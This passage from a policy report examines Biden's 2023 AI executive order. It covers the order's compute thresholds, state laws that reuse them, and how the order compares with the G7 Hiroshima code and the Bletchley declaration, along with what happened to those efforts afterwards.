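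The article also warned that if presidents used IEEPA too freely, someone might challenge it in court and weaken the sanctions system as well. Allison and Triolo wrote that Biden's AI order leaned heavily on IEEPA, but only its provisions on cloud providers do.

Allison and Triolo preferred an international arrangement in which developers would report to their own governments, which would then share selected information. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had notified its government. This would meet the French objection but do little about customers whose governments did not take part. China was the hardest case. Allison and Triolo acknowledged the problem and left it for later diplomacy.

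They expected the complaints to change some details of the rule but not stop it, and said policymakers aimed to finish it by the end of 2024. Policymakers do not appear to have issued a final version before Trump revoked the order.

### A crude measure of danger

Scharre told Henshall that computing power was a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which were what policymakers cared about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models over time. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists added that companies might deliberately keep their models just under the threshold, especially if reporting put their trade secrets at risk.

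OpenAI released GPT-5, the model Schneider had used as his test case, in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5 and attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of data. A separate Epoch AI list puts GPT-4.5 at about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 would have stayed below the order's threshold.

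A larger number does not guarantee a more capable model either. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

It is also unclear which computation counts toward the thresholds. Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) asked whether a company that made five test runs before the final one should add up the computation from all six. The answer could matter a great deal. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once the experiments behind it are included.

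Fist replied in his article on the cloud rule that computing thresholds were the only real way to define a model's capabilities in advance. Training computation is loosely correlated with performance. When Epoch AI estimated the computation behind known models from their test scores alone, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Fist's argument for the threshold is convincing if the aim is to decide which companies to question. The order did not treat a model as dangerous just because its training used more than 10^26 operations, so a company with a harmless model above that line only had to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and only regular updates to the threshold or a second test based on models' abilities could make it less likely. Biden had told Commerce to make such updates, so this weakness depended partly on when they came.

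### A target list for spies

Brookings' main objection was that foreign spies would want the companies' reports. The security measures described in them could help spies steal a model, and the cluster locations would give them targets for a cyberattack. The government had failed to stop hackers in the 2010s from taking data on tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that keeps federal employees' records. Brookings advised Commerce to assume that spies would steal whatever it collected and to ask only for very general information.

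The worry about locations now looks weaker, because large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to compile a public database of them and their power capacity. A government list would add some detail, but a capable foreign intelligence service could find most of the sites without it.

The worry about security measures is harder to answer because that information is not public, and hackers could steal it despite a promise of confidentiality. But if the reports were very general, officials would find it hard to notice that a company was protecting a powerful model badly, and stolen weights are a national security problem too. Toner defended disclosure more broadly, telling Henshall that the government had to be better informed because the companies were saying they did not know what their systems could do and thought they might be dangerous. A reasonable compromise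 would be for officials to inspect the details at the company and keep only a short summary.

### How 10^26 has aged

The first known model above the 10^26 threshold was xAI's Grok 3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so no company is known to have released a model above the threshold while the order was in force. But xAI presumably did much of the work on Grok 3 during that time and would have had to report its plans.

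In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

The true count is hard to establish. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an outsider's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for a model from Anthropic that it identifies as "probably Mythos 5". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold basic facts such as the size of their models and datasets. Reports like those Biden required would have given the government better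 numbers, but the public might not have seen them.

Clusters have outgrown their threshold more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 35 times Fist's figure for the threshold. Under the worked example's assumptions, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 hours at 40 percent utilization.

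State lawmakers have nevertheless kept the number. California's legislature first used it in a 2024 bill, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, which combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill but signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, which settles part of Brookings' question about counting, but it does not mention test runs.

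SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties as 10^26 operations become cheaper.

New York copied both the computing and the revenue thresholds into its RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The European Union set its computing threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold, but had estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

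California's lawmakers expected the computing threshold to go out of date. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether the definition still describes the most advanced models. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favor keeping some measure of computation, even if the threshold changes. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

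## How did the order fit with the Bletchley summit and the G7 code?

Biden signed the order in the same week that the G7 published its code of conduct for advanced AI and countries at the Bletchley summit issued their declaration. American officials had taken part in both efforts, and the three documents have much in common.

### Four days

On October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the order, the G7 (2023) issued a statement in which the leaders of seven large democracies, including the United States, welcomed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks that began while Japan chaired the group.

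On November 1, Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement". Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, announced that the United States would set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST.

Britain announced its own AI Safety Institute on November 2. On the same day, ten AI companies and a smaller group of governments backed a statement on testing new models.

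### Three texts compared

| | The order | The Hiroshima code | The Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Federal agencies, and companies above the computing thresholds | Nobody; any organization could endorse it | Nobody; governments made political promises |
| What developers were to do | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the government | Follow eleven actions, including testing, public reporting and protecting model weights | Test for safety and be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities |
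| Main dangers named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | The same weapons; cyberattacks; self-replication; bias; disinformation | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation |
| Enforcement | Penalties under the DPA for willfully refusing to report | None, but a promise to develop monitoring tools | None, but a promise to meet again |

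Biden's order used stronger language than the G7 code or the Bletchley declaration. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance," which the seven governments "call on" organizations to follow. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories went no further than "encourage."

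All three texts support safety testing. Biden's statement of policy in the Federal Register called for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". The G7 wanted developers to test at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The Bletchley signatories gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not specify when to test.

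A company that followed the G7 code would already have had much of the information the order required it to report. Both texts cover the protection of model weights and tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The main difference is that the G7 asked developers to publish the test results, whereas Biden required companies to send them to the government.

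The code also went further than the order on dangerous models. The G7 wrote that organizations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Biden's reporting rules contain no such restriction. But the G7 left each developer to judge its own risks, so a company could endorse the code and still release a model that outside experts considered dangerous.

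Of the three, only the order used numbers to decide which models it covered. The Bletchley signatories defined "frontier" AI as models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. That definition stays current as the technology advances, but a company could not tell in advance whether a planned model would meet it.

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July and September 2023. Both the order and the G7 code built on those commitments, as Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) points out, which explains their overlap.

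### The order's instructions on work abroad

Section 11 of Biden's order told the Secretary of State to encourage allies to support commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made". The order also told the State Department to lead work on a "strong international framework" for AI and to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations. Elsewhere, Biden included "our competitors" among the countries with which the government should promote AI safety, which left room for talks with China.

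The other instructions were more technical. The Commerce Department had 270 days to plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad, on subjects from terminology to risk management, and another 180 days to report on progress. Homeland Security had 270 days to plan how to persuade other countries to adopt its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. The State Department and the US aid agency were to write a research agenda that covered AI's effects on labor markets worldwide.

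Section 11 of the order does not name the summit or the Hiroshima code, and most of it excludes military and intelligence matters. Harris addressed military AI separately in London, where she announced that 30 countries, not including China, had joined an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

### What Lawfare carried

Lawfare's contributors wrote little about the summit. According to Baker's notes to episode 480 of The Cyberlaw Podcast, Dempsey was "a little more willing" to "diss" the Bletchley text than the OMB guidance. Baker adds, "It doesn't say all that much, and what it does say isn't binding," though it is unclear how much of this is his summary of Dempsey. He does not mention the Hiroshima code in the notes.

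Lawfare also carried ChinaTalk's *London AI Summit + OpenAI Dev Day!*, whose notes are even shorter. Schneider's guests were Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. They discussed what "AI diplomacy is looking like post-Bletchley Park", but the notes include none of their arguments.

*The Brussels Defect*, a later November episode of The Cyberlaw Podcast, covered negotiations over the AI Act, a proposed European Union law. Mark MacCarthy, who had just published a book on regulating digital industries, said that France and Germany had demanded an overhaul and that members of the European Parliament had walked out of the talks. Baker said the drafters had set out to hurt American AI companies and accidentally hit a French and a German one. He took this as proof that regulating too early is worse than regulating too late.

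That is a hostile account of the drafters' motives. A plainer explanation is that the Act dated from 2021 and had not anticipated general-purpose models like OpenAI's GPT series, so the negotiators had to add rules for them late in the process. Baker was right that the early start caused trouble, but the walkout did not stop the law, and the two sides reached an agreement within weeks.

A search found no Lawfare pieces from October or November 2023 on the Hiroshima code. Guests may have discussed it on air, but the available notes do not mention it.

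### Did Bletchley matter?

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, shared Dempsey's low opinion of the declaration. It called the declaration a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that created no new mechanism. It also argued that China's participation was not much of a breakthrough, because all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

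The Lowy article counts only one commitment in the declaration, to work together on trustworthy AI, but the signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. These promises are modest, but others can see whether a government keeps them.

CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* gave the fullest reply to the skeptics. It called China's inclusion "a boon to international AI safety" and said the declaration gave governments a common language for their shared interests. The UNESCO comparison weakens this argument but does not refute it. China had already endorsed general principles on AI ethics, but at Bletchley it joined rival governments in endorsing the much more specific claim that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident.

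The case for the new institutes is stronger, because they could hire people and test models. CSIS reported that seven leading AI developers had committed to letting the British institute test their next models before release. Even the Lowy article said that the testing agreement might have more substance than the declaration.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) publicly described the agreement in terms softer than a commitment, saying that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together. China's signature had made the summit declaration notable, but China did not take part in the testing agreement, which had the most practical content.

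The summit was also only partly responsible for the institutes. Britain formed its institute from an existing task force, which had already been privately testing models from developers including Anthropic. Anthropic called this the most technically sophisticated work it had done with any government. It had long asked for more public spending on testing, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it was also one of the few companies that could compare governments from experience.

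Baker's description of the declaration was accurate but less useful as a verdict on the summit, because nobody had expected a binding text. One policymaker told CSIS that binding international rules on AI were unlikely soon, and that the G7 code was meant to establish basic principles among allies before other countries joined.

### The United States tries to lead

Three months later, Lawfare published a fuller analysis, *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024). Raul and Mushka, both lawyers at Sidley Austin, argued that Biden was trying to keep the United States from repeating with AI its experience with data privacy. Congress had never passed a comprehensive privacy law, so the European Union had set the rules that American companies followed around the world.

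They first cited speed. Agencies had to meet most of the order's deadlines before the end of 2024, while many of the AI Act's duties would not apply until two or three years after it took effect. They also noted that Harris, in Britain, presented American policies as a "model for global policy". The Lowy article had described the same thing more critically, saying that Biden "effectively pre-empted the summit" by signing the order just before it.

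Raul and Mushka called Bletchley a diplomatic success but a limited one, because the openness it asked of companies was voluntary. Biden's order went further by requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, which they described as "hard" power. They mentioned the G7 code only in passing.

They were right that the United States had moved first, and there was some sign of its influence. They noted that European negotiators added a computing threshold to the AI Act after Biden signed the order, but didn't claim the Europeans had copied it. Their argument was weaker on whether American leadership would last. They wrote that Biden's tight deadlines probably reflected the coming election and its "possibility of executive turnover", but they gave this little weight in their conclusion. Trump revoked the order less than a year later, which no single European leader could have done to the AI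 Act.

### What became of the summits, the institute and the code

The summits have continued, with less emphasis on safety. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists the February 2026 summit in New Delhi as the fourth, following Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Attendance and the number of signatures had grown. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments.

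Time wrote that the meeting was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic event and that China was "all but absent". China could thus endorse a declaration while hardly taking part in the summit that produced it, so its signature at Bletchley looks like weaker evidence of cooperation. The next summit is due in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

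The American institute outlived the order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, found that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference, while others hoped that access to Trump would bring more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

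The center still helps build tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center, covering knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. The best model answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

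The center still has no law of its own. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The G7 kept its promise to develop a way of monitoring the Hiroshima code. It gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. In February 2025, the OECD launched a system for companies to report publicly on how they follow the code's eleven actions. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. Companies describe their own practices, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed by the OECD is not an endorsement or certification.

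In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 organizations pledged to use it. The list included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transit operator. The growing number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how closely the developers of the most powerful models follow the code. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, were not on the May list, though organizations can submit reports at any time.
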